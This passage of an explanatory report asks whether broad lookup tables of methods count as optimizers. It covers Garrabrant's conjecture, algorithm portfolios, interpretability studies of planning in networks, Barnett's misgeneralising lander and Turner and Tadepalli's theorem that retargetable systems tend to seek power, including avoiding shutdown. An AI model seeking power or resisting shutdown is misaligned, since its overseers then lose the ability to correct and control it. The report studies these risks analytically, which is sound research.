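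Yudkowsky argues that the real source of the papers is whatever picks out the right table, even if that table comes from a bin containing every possible table of its size. A philosopher might imagine such a bin to avoid crediting whatever wrote the table, since the factory that filled the bin did nothing to favour sensible tables. A bin of all tables as large as the table of safes would contain 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them. Specifying one takes a trillion bits, as many as writing the table out, so filling the bin would save no work.

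We can divide the credit by measuring optimization as the logarithm of the number of random tries needed to get a result. Getting a correct table of safes would take about 2^1,000,000,000,000 random tries, so the table represents about a trillion bits of optimization, all of it done before the first customer arrived. Choosing the right entry from a million adds only 20 bits for each request.

But the safes also show that these trillion bits need not come from an optimizer. The combinations came from coin tosses, and the builder of the table only had to copy the manufacturer's record. The builder was presumably an optimizer, but contributed little more than the idea of copying the record. There is no existing record of methods for making paperclips cheaply, so someone or something has to find them.

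### Garrabrant's conjecture

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A system might have such an architecture if it searches for an output that its model of the world predicts will achieve its goal. A giant lookup table seems to be a counterexample, because it could behave like an agent without containing a world model, a goal or a search process.

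Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture allows for such tables. In this version, a program that behaves like an agent must have agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that drew the observer's attention to it. A giant lookup table is then not a direct counterexample, because a search by something agent-like may be the only way to produce one. A program that prints every possible table isn't a counterexample either, since someone would have to point out the table that behaves like an agent. Garrabrant hoped for a result like the claim that correlation does imply causation. Two things can be correlated because one causes the other, because they share a cause, or because of how someone chose the cases, and the conjecture allows for a similar range of explanations.

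A counterexample to the conjecture would be a table that no optimizer produced or selected. Small tables can arise by luck. For example, ten safes with two-bit combinations need a table of only 20 bits, and twenty coin tosses produce the right one about once in a million attempts. The conjecture can therefore hold only with high probability, as Garrabrant suggested, and only for behaviour too improbable to be luck.

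Another contributor to the discussion conjectured that every *short* proof of agent-like behaviour points to an agent-like architecture. Checking every entry would prove that a table of a million methods works, but that proof is long. If an optimizer wrote the methods, one could give a shorter proof by explaining why that optimizer is reliable. For the safes, however, one could give a short proof by citing the manufacturer's records. If opening a million safes on request counts as agent-like behaviour, this version of the conjecture seems false.

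### The wasp and its ancestors

One commenter tested the idea on the *Sphex* wasp, which has a reputation for responding to the same stimulus the same way every time. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. According to a well-known story, if someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, even if this happens forty times. The commenter asked whether the wasp is not an agent, or whether she is part of a larger agent that did its searching through the lives of her ancestors.

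Garrabrant wanted the definition of agent-like architecture to be broad enough to include evolution. But evolution might be unable to produce behaviour much more flexible than a wasp's unless it also produced a mesa-optimizer, such as an animal that can plan. If so, sufficiently flexible behaviour would be evidence of an optimizer more recent than evolution.

The wasp is less rigid than the anecdote suggests. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who moved one wasp's cricket forty times with the same result. But in another colony, Fabre found wasps that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The version cognitive scientists repeat comes from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, which left out such results. The wasps' flexibility doesn't affect the commenter's question much, because a table can also store changes in behaviour,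 such as skipping the fourth inspection.

More seriously, the conjecture may become trivial. The commenter pointed out that the conjecture is easy to guarantee if a "world model" can be anything that carries information about the world and "search" any process that provides information about outcomes. Bringing about a specific outcome more reliably than chance takes information about that outcome, which must have come from somewhere. Another participant proposed calling behaviour agent-like if it makes some consequence, specified in advance, more likely than it would be by chance. Such behaviour requires information about the world and a way of using it to choose actions, though a bacterium or a lookup table may have both built in. The participant admitted that the definition and this requirement were almost the same statement, and that every attempt to be more specific made the "theorem"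 more like X = X.

The part about the observer's attention carries a similar risk. Every program anyone discusses came to their attention through some person, and people are agents. If that were enough, the conjecture would hold for any program. It needs to require that the selection process explains the improbable behaviour. Someone who picks the right table out of the bin supplies a trillion bits of information, whereas finding a working table on a shelf supplies almost none and leaves the table's origin unexplained.

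### Obfuscated optimizers

Chantiel's clause for "obfuscated" optimizers, which no short change can redirect, also refers to the process that produced a system. Chantiel reasons that the shortest description of such an optimizer would probably mention a process that aimed to make something good at optimizing and hard to redirect. That process would be an optimizer too. If it were also obfuscated, its shortest description would probably mention an earlier process, and the chain would have to end at an optimizer that isn't obfuscated. The clause therefore counts anything as an optimizer if the shortest way to describe it is as the output of a system optimizing to make an obfuscated optimizer. Chantiel found this rather ad hoc and thought it might be possible to ignore the problem.

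The clause matters for the table of methods if the definition also includes Chantiel's other amendment, which excludes giant groups of unrelated parts, because the clause could readmit what that amendment excludes. It would not readmit the table of safes, whose shortest description is essentially the list of combinations. But if a compact optimizer wrote the table of methods, the table's shortest description may be that optimizer plus a list of objectives, which describes the table as the output of an optimizer.

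Read strictly, the clause still doesn't count the table as an optimizer, because the optimizer that wrote it was trying to write good methods, not to make anything hard to redirect. The table is very easy to redirect, since someone can set its selector to always pick the same entry. But suppose the optimizer's task was to write the same methods and seal them so that nobody could change what the table does. The optimizer would then have both aims Chantiel describes, if doing well on many objectives counts as being good at optimizing. The sealed table might therefore qualify when the ordinary one doesn't, although both only look up stored methods. We can't decide the case without already knowing whether a table of methods is an optimizer, because the clause uses that word.

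A looser clause could count anything as an optimizer if its shortest description is as the output of an optimizer. This would readmit the ordinary table, but also many things that the definition should exclude. For example, the shortest description of a printed list of the best routes between a thousand cities might be a map and a route-finding program, but nobody would call the list an optimizer.

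### Two identical tables

Two tables of a trillion bits each could match in every bit even if an optimizer computed the first and coin tosses produced the second. The chance of such a match is one in 2^1,000,000,000,000, a number with about 301 billion digits. If the same selector runs both tables, they will give the same response to every request and fail on the same new objectives, so they are equally dangerous.

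Only a label based on actual history separates a computed table from an identical one made by chance. Block's footnote about the cosmic accident implies that both are equally unintelligent. Yudkowsky also concludes that a table drawn from the bin by chance would not be conscious. On his account the computed table isn't conscious either, because the consciousness was in the process that produced it. Chantiel's clause can't distinguish the tables, even though it seems to be about origins. A shortest description depends only on the bits, so the shortest description of the chance-made table may also mention an optimizer that had nothing to do with it.

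Such a label is useful to an inspector who has checked only some of a table's entries. If one optimizer wrote all the entries and the first thousand work, the rest probably work too, whereas if the entries came from coin tosses, the success of the first thousand is no evidence about the others. The label can't help anyone who already knows the full contents of both tables to predict what they will do.

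Checking entries at random reduces the need to know what wrote the table. If a thousand random entries out of a million all work, then almost certainly more than 99 per cent of the table works. But if only ten entries are harmful, the inspector has about a 99 per cent chance of missing them all, and then it helps to know what wrote the table. An optimizer with an objective of its own might have written a few methods that serve that objective, and an inspector who knew about the optimizer could look for them. Coin tosses have no objective, so a table written by them would have no such pattern.

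A table's history also helps predict what will happen next. If the optimizer that wrote the first table is still running, it may be able to supply a method for an objective that isn't on the list, whereas more coin tosses are unlikely to do the same for the second table. An inspector who finds a broad table therefore has reason to look for its source, even if the table can never do anything new.

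None of this is a reason to call the first table an optimizer. If being produced by an optimizer were enough, a toaster would qualify, because engineers designed it. Every trained neural network would also qualify, because the training process is an optimizer. The label would then no longer distinguish mesa-optimizers from other networks.

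## Real systems made partly of special-purpose methods

Nobody has built a very broad table of unrelated methods, but many real systems combine special-purpose methods with some way of choosing among them. How close such a system comes to a pure table depends on how much its methods have in common and how much computation it takes to choose among them.

### Algorithm portfolios

Computer scientists build systems like this on purpose. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975, published 1976), Rice set out the general task of picking a suitable algorithm for each problem. The survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* presents a form of the model in which a program computes features f(x) of a problem x, and a selection mapping S uses them to return an algorithm, S(f(x)).

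The table of methods is a limiting case of this model, in which the only feature is the objective's number and S is the index. The number carries no information about how to achieve the objective, so the table has no method for a number that isn't in its index. Features that describe a problem's structure would let a selector treat a new problem like similar old ones. However, no selector can be perfect, because Guo showed in 2003, in a result the survey cites, that the algorithm selection problem is undecidable in general.

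SATzilla is a well-known portfolio for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on yes/no variables, such as "A or B is true" and "B and C are not both true". The task is to find values that meet every condition or prove that none exist. With 300 variables, there are too many combinations to try one by one. Engineers translate many planning, scheduling and verification problems into this form.

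No SAT solver is best on every problem, and one that is fast on some problems can be far slower than other solvers on others. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) therefore ran each solver on a set of training problems and fitted a formula that predicts the logarithm of its running time as a weighted sum of the problem's features and of products of pairs of features. SATzilla first runs two solvers briefly on a new problem, in case it is easy. It then computes the features, predicts how long each solver would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. In the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants, SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze.

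*Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) describes a simpler selector that uses a nearest-neighbour rule. It finds the training problems most similar to the new one and picks a solver that did well on them. Similar SAT problems often suit the same solver, whereas matching by similarity is nearly useless for randomly chosen objectives. A wrong choice also matters less than dialling the wrong combination on a safe, because a badly chosen solver may still find the answer eventually.

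SATzilla counts as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because most of its parts are solvers that search for values satisfying a given formula. The solvers also meet Wentworth's definition, at least for problems that can be translated into SAT. The amendment that excludes groups of unrelated parts doesn't exclude SATzilla, since every solver works on an enormous number of problems. Xu and colleagues note that removing a solver can improve the portfolio, because the selector sometimes picks the wrong one, whereas removing a method from the table of safes always means losing a safe.

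The selector is also a small optimizer, since it compares solvers by an explicit score, their predicted running time. But picking one of eight solvers provides at most three bits of optimization, while finding the only solution to a problem with 300 variables provides about 300 bits. The portfolio is organized like a table of methods, but the solvers do almost all of the optimization. Turning it into a pure table would require replacing the solvers with stored answers.

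### The human mind

Humans are among the clearest optimizers under Chantiel's definition, but some influential theories describe the mind as a collection of special-purpose mechanisms. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that intelligence comes from many kinds of simple processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. In one of his examples, a child builds a tower of blocks using a process called Builder, which calls on other processes to start the tower, add blocks and stop. The process that adds blocks calls on Find, Get and Put, which call on simpler processes.

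The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of specialised tools. They argued on evolutionary grounds that separate mechanisms for choosing food and choosing a partner should do better than a single general one, because success in one is quite different from success in the other.

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence uses a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, people need to turn over E and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter choose exactly those cards. In experiments that Cosmides published in 1989, about three quarters succeeded when the rule concerned who had earned a benefit. The result held even for unfamiliar rules, such as one that allowed only men with tattoos to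 eat cassava root. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that perception and language depend on specialised modules, but in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he denied that the whole mind consists of them. One of his objections concerns what this report calls the selector. A module for detecting cheats should run only in social exchanges, so something has to recognise those exchanges among all the other situations a person meets. That mechanism must handle a wider range of inputs than the module does, and if it is also a module, the same question arises about its own inputs. Fodor also argued that people judge an explanation partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe, which a module limited to one kind of information can't do.

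The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett replied in 2005 that the mind may not need a central selector. The enzymes in a cell are all exposed to the same mixture of molecules, and each acts only on those that fit it. Modules could similarly all have access to the same information and each respond only to what matches its own conditions, so that selection would be distributed among them.

Even if the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, the amendment would probably still count humans as optimizers, because a module that specialises in one kind of problem can serve many objectives. Someone who is good at spotting cheats can use that ability to run an honest shop or to avoid getting caught cheating. Minsky's Find and Get help a child put the blocks away as well as build with them. Wentworth similarly argues that rules of thumb in planning tend to depend on the environment but not much on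 the goal. Favouring roads that lead towards the destination helps with most road trips, but not with moderating an online debate.

The amendment would exclude humans only if each module in the human mind served its own fixed goal and was almost useless for any other. A person with a mind like that could hardly take up a new goal. Wentworth's example of the opposite is a man named Benito, who did a decent job at a wide variety of tasks even though he did most of them only once. If research nevertheless showed that human minds were tables of unrelated methods with a plain index, humans would not count as optimizers under the amendment. Most people would probably take that as a reason to drop it.

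The size of the genome also makes such a result unlikely. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or at most about six billion bits. Even if the genome did nothing else, it could specify only about 6,000 unrelated methods of a million bits each. People can pursue far more objectives than that, so they must reuse their inborn methods or learn new ones. A mechanism for learning is also useful for many objectives.

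### Does training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues wrote their definition with trained neural networks in mind. They argued that training on varied tasks tends to produce search because it favours compact solutions. A network needs less information to store a method for working out its responses than to store every response.

Wentworth attributes the preference for compactness to the number of networks that contain each method. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters, each either on or off. If a search method needs 1,000 of them to have the right values, the other 9,000 can take any values, so 2^9,000 networks contain the method. If a bundle of special-purpose rules needs 3,000 parameters to have the right values, only 2^7,000 networks contain it. Training that starts from a random network is therefore much more likely to find the search method. Wentworth adds that a search that calls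 itself on smaller problems saves more space, because it doesn't need a new method for each part.

Vendrov replied in 2022 that a network also has to work within a fixed computing budget. He sketched a typical budget of about 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications each, or 5 billion in total. If predicting the consequences of one plan takes a billion multiplications, the network can compare only five plans. A bundle of good rules may do better with the same budget, even if it takes many more bits to describe. Vendrov also doubted that training favours short descriptions strongly enough to make up for the computation that searching requires.

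*Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, adds a reason that concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Information passes through a transformer's layers once for each word it produces, and each layer has its own parameters. If a search needs to evaluate positions at ten different layers, the network has to learn the evaluation ten times. Search then loses much of its advantage in compactness. (A model that writes out its reasoning avoids part of this problem, because it runs through all its layers again for every word.)

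Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly because they define "search" differently. Vendrov's budget argument is strongest against processes that try many complete plans. Wentworth replied that efficient search does little of this. It can solve an easier version of a problem first and use the result as a guide, as in the earlier example of the grocery trip. One commenter expected powerful networks to learn many rules of thumb and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree.

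### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Some of the best evidence for bundles of rules comes from simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem. If this made the right answer much less likely, the component was important. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers.

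Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, or to a range of values for one of the two numbers. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to patterns of this kind. Together, several weak clues can pick out one answer. For example, only 158, 168 and 178 lie between 150 and 180 and end in 8. Of these, only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

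To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and it usually fell less on other problems. The model also made mistakes with no neurons switched off. This happened because the matching neurons gave the right answer less support in total, not because too few rules applied. Failed problems had more matching neurons on average than solved ones.

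This mechanism is very different from a lookup table. There are about half a million subtractions that use whole numbers up to 1,000 and have no negative answers. By Harwood's formula, a table of them would take at least 15 million bits. The 3,200 neurons have room for about 630 million, which is enough for the table, but they don't behave like one. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 helps with about 26,000 subtractions, whereas a row in a table helps with one. The network also has no separate selector. As in Barrett's picture of the mind, each neuron responds to its own pattern, and the answer with the highest total score wins. The network does compare scores at the end, but so does an ordinary image classifier, which Hubinger and colleagues don't count as an optimizer.

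Later work found more structure in how the rules fit together. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues identified separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. While a model was adding 347 and 231, they replaced the activity of its units group with that group's activity from 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, which has the units digit of the other sum. Handling the digits separately is closer to Levesque's Book B, which adds numbers one column at a time. If no column needs a carry, 146 single-digit facts cover all 108,900 sums of two three-digit numbers. But the separation is only partial. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the hundreds group's activity produced exactly the expected answer 68.5 per cent of the time, and replacing the tens group's activity did so 33 per cent of the time.

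The rules also work across different ways of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons used in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may simply carry the answer, so this is better evidence that the neurons play the same role in each format than that they do the whole calculation.

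The methods overlap less across operations. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Other networks learn exact procedures. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews evidence for both special-purpose methods and exact procedures, including small networks that add by a method based on waves.

### Planning in a puzzle game

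The strongest evidence for learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of how the game works.

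Researchers trained simple classifiers to read the network's activity at each square and predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Together the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced some that were blocked. The routes also improved when the researchers made the network wait before its first move.

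The researchers then checked that the network uses these routes. They made 200 levels where the player can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and altered the network's activity to favour the long path. Depending on the layer, the network took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent after random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they made it push a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts.

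Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Small groups of weights extend a planned route one square at a time, and the network applies the same weights at every square. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another route take over. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers erased planned routes from the network's memory between moves, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they erased parts that don't store routes.

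In this network, the methods share almost everything, and selection is part of the planning. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, but after the researchers strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level, which a table of stored boards could not do. But the process also contains rules of thumb. For example, the weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue. Its range of goals is also narrow. The targets can be anywhere on the board, but the goal is always to push boxes onto them.

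The network's design may have helped it learn to search. It runs the same three layers three times before each move, so it can repeat a planning step without learning it again. This fits the argument in *Searching for Search*, although one game and one type of network are too little evidence to tell how often training produces search.

### Networks that mix search with habit

Leela Chess Zero's transformer can look ahead without reusing its layers. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though this varies greatly from position to position. Leela's developers train the network to predict which moves a separate search program will rank highest, so it could in principle have learned only the results of searching, without looking ahead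 itself.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was another move. In these puzzles the network still represented the later moves of the winning line, so its look-ahead seemed to be working. However, 87.3 per cent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer play. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

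Leela therefore contains both look-ahead and learned habits. An inspector who found the look-ahead would be right to report a search process, but the habits sometimes determine the move instead. The deletion test for a table containing a search program is also harder to apply to Leela, because its look-ahead and habits use many of the same layers.

Language models seem to plan in a more fragmented way. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this reliably. Switching off the features that represented the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them where a model had failed made it more likely.

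The same models planned much less when they wrote rhyming couplets. They often had the rhyme sound ready in advance but showed little sign of shaping the rest of the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than one mechanism for every task. They suspect that larger models plan more, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own choices, may encourage planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that whether a model has internal plans that affect its output depends on its size and design. The largest Qwen-3 model in the circuit experiments is far smaller than today's leading models, so these results may be weak evidence of how those models plan.

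Evidence that a network plans is also easy to overstate. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained networks to find food in a large simulated world and could predict a network's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal activity. They suggest that planning may not be a yes-or-no matter. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that predicting a system's future outputs doesn't show that it plans, since a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable. The Sokoban experiments are stronger evidence because changing the network's plan changed what it did.

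Piecemeal planning is a problem for the amendment about groups of parts. Suppose a network had thousands of separate planners, each of which searched for a way to achieve one objective and was no help in building the others. The amendment would exclude the network because its parts are unrelated, even though each planner would be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The amendment therefore needs an exception for parts that search, and an inspector would have to look inside the methods to apply that exception.

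## Whether a broad table is as dangerous as an optimizer

Every way of excluding the table of methods seems to need exceptions, and some of these require an inspector to read the methods themselves. Chantiel's other suggestion avoids this work by leaving the definition alone and letting it count the table as an optimizer. The argument in the August 2021 post has three steps:

1. The main reason to call anything an optimizer is to detect systems that are powerful or dangerous.
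2. A system with a method for almost any objective is potentially very powerful and dangerous.
3. It therefore doesn't matter much if the definition counts such a system as an optimizer by mistake.

Chantiel then suggests looking for power and danger directly, without deciding what counts as an optimizer. Chantiel's example is an alien drone that takes control of worlds "on mere reflex". It isn't an optimizer, but it is just as dangerous as one, because it scores very highly on the objective of putting the world under alien control. Looking for danger directly would also avoid the problem of loopholes in a definition.

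### What the label is for

The drone is a good reason to look for danger directly, and it shows that Chantiel's definition is an unreliable test for danger. The drone serves one objective, and presumably no short change would make it good at unrelated ones, so it doesn't meet the definition. A table can also be broad without being dangerous. One with the solutions to a million crosswords scores unusually highly on a million objectives but could hardly hurt anyone. Chantiel's imagined system is alarming because "any objective" includes the harmful ones. To tell whether a smaller table is dangerous, someone has to check which objectives it covers.

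The label also has uses besides detecting danger. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) asks when trained networks will be optimizers and what their objectives will be. The second question only makes sense for a system with its own objective.

Matthew Barnett's post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* argues that humans don't fit the strict definition, because most of their optimization isn't explicit, yet are dangerous. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition, but that solutions often do. For example, an inspector who believes that a network is an optimizer in the strict sense may search its weights for the objective and check that it is the intended one. If the network is actually a table of a million methods, this effort could be wasted even if the system is dangerous, because the inspector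 would find a million objectives, none of which is the system's own.

How much this matters depends on where people expect disasters to come from. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* contrasts two approaches. Hubinger focuses on objectives because he thinks the most important catastrophic failures are intentional, meaning they come from a misaligned objective. The other approach focuses on how a system's behaviour carries over to new conditions, and relies less on that assumption. Someone who takes Hubinger's approach has little reason to treat a table as an optimizer, since its objectives come from its users, while someone who takes the other will want to know what the table does in untested conditions.

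### A lander that steers by colour

Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a "switch-case agent", which is very similar to a table with a selector. The agent identifies the state of the world and performs the sequence of actions stored for that state. It never compares strategies or ranks outcomes.

In Barnett's example, an agent learns to land a spacecraft on a pad between two flags, and the pad is always red during training. The agent ends up with three rules. If red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right one at 50 per cent. If red ground is to the right, it swaps the two settings, and if red ground is directly below, it runs both thrusters at 35 per cent. When the agent later meets a blue pad and a red crater, it steers competently towards the crater. It makes this mistake without searching, though a network that searched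 for red things could make the same one.

The lander isn't a pure table, however, because its three rules respond to a pattern, the direction of the red ground, and so cover every position of the spacecraft. A table that listed only the exact camera images from training would have no entry for a blue pad or a red crater, so it would fall back on its default action. It might crash, but it wouldn't fly skilfully to the wrong place, because that requires some generalisation, which a pure table lacks.

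Barnett argued that the same design could become very capable if its actions included complex subroutines, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger saw this as ordinary optimization with a switch that determines the objective. He was uncertain, but thought that a system probably needs optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that describing such a system by its "objective" may explain no more than its source code does. If someone agrees to let a coin flip decide whether they become a doctor or a lawyer, it seems unnatural to say that they are maximising one strange objective that covers both cases.

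The lander example also shows a limit to looking for danger directly. Every pad in training is red, so the lander could pass every test its designers ran there. To foresee the mistake, the designers would have to think of testing other colours or know that the rules respond to colour. People can find some dangers by testing alone, but to find others they need to know something about how a system works, even if it isn't an optimizer.

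### Retargetability without search

Breadth could also be dangerous if systems that can pursue many objectives tend to stay switched on, or to gather resources, whatever objective they receive. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a theorem that supports a version of this idea without assuming that the system searches.

One of their examples is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the two fruits. A setting θ is whatever input controls the player's choice, such as a score for each outcome. f(A | θ) is the probability that the player gets an outcome in A under that setting, and f(B | θ) is the probability that he gets one in B. The setting favours whichever set has the higher probability.

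Someone can rearrange a setting, for instance by swapping the scores of two outcomes. All the rearrangements of one setting form its orbit. The function f is n-retargetable from A to B if each orbit has n rearrangements, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions:

- Each of them turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
- The results are always allowed settings.
- Two different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even if they start from different settings that favour A.

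Theorem 3.6 states that if f is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit

(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A).

The proof only requires counting. Suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. Each of the n rearrangements turns them into k different settings that favour B, with no overlap between rearrangements. At least n × k settings in the orbit therefore favour B.

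In the Pac-Man game, suppose the player always picks the outcome with the highest score, and the scores are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these scores to death, the cherry and the apple. The player chooses death in two of them and survives in the other four. Swapping death's score with either fruit's turns any assignment that favours death into one that favours survival, so the rule is 2-retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli describe this tendency towards survival as seeking power because a living player has more options than a dead one.

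Another of their examples needs no scores. The setting is a whole number from 1 to 6. The rule picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A | B | B | B | B | B |

Only setting 1 favours A. Swapping 1 with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 turns it into a setting that favours B. These five swaps produce five different settings, so the rule is 5-retargetable, and five times as many settings favour B as favour A.

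This rule is a lookup table with six rows. It doesn't search or rank anything, yet it meets the theorem's conditions, which depend only on which choice follows from which setting. For example, a Pac-Man player that stored a route for each of the six ways to assign the scores would survive under four of them, just as a player that compares outcomes would. If a table and an optimizer respond the same way to every objective on a list, they have the same tendencies on that list. This is good support for Chantiel's view that the difference between them may not matter.

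But a table isn't retargetable just because it has many rows. If the six-row table picked B for setting 1 and A for the others, five settings would favour A. Turner and Tadepalli also give the example of a rule that picks A whatever the setting.

A system may also be unable to reach the outcomes in B. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to train players that leave the first room. If the rewards depend on which items the player collects, no choice of rewards gets DQN to train a player that leaves, so DQN isn't retargetable away from that room. Go-Explore explores much better and probably is retargetable. A table without a method for leaving the room isn't retargetable away from it either. If its builder adds such methods, the table can become retargetable, which fits Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that more impressive algorithms tend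 to be more retargetable.

### What counting settings leaves out

The theorem counts settings but doesn't account for how likely each one is. If someone rolls a fair die to choose a row of the six-row table, the table picks B five times out of six. If a user enters 1 nine times out of ten, the table picks A at least nine times out of ten.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point against a 2021 theorem that Turner and Tadepalli's work extends. In an example from his *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a man can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. This doesn't mean the man had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and capacity to learn make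 some assignments far more likely than others.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also objects that the 2021 theorem assumes very little about the people who design agents. People want to know what will happen given the choices that designers actually make. Choosing a good reward function may be hard, but Thorstad says that this needs a separate argument. For a table of methods, the relevant choices are its users' requests, which an operator can record. The operator also has reason to worry about rare requests, since one malicious user is enough to cause harm if the table has a harmful method.

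The count also depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. Suppose the ghost in the Pac-Man game could catch the player on any of ten squares, and we counted each square as a separate outcome. There would be ten deaths and two fruits, so most ways of assigning scores would favour death. Thorstad makes a similar point with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland replaces the usual single shutdown state and is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as more or less the same, we can't predict much about its behaviour from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown is weaker too.

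What the settings score also matters. *Montezuma's Revenge* offers five first moves. If a setting scores the moves themselves and the player takes the best one, four times as many settings favour another move as favour "down". But if every move except "down" leads to death and the settings score final outcomes instead, most of them favour "down". Turner and Tadepalli consider a system less worrying, but also less useful, if it is retargetable only over actions rather than over outcomes.

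Even the word "most" can mislead. A comment below Turner's forum post about the paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, gives an example in which three options score as follows under three settings:

| Option | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

X beats Y under two of the settings, Y beats Z under two, and Z beats X under two, so there is no overall favourite. The commenter later found that such cycles don't arise when f can take only two values, which covers a table whose methods each either always or never reach a given set of outcomes. Turner had hesitated to share the paper for fear of encouraging conventional worries about utility maximisation, which the post calls "subtly misguided".

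These limits apply to optimizers as much as to tables, so they don't show that a table is safer. But because of them, the theorem can't establish that a broad table is dangerous. That requires finding out what the table's methods do and who will use them.

### Equal breadth, different risks

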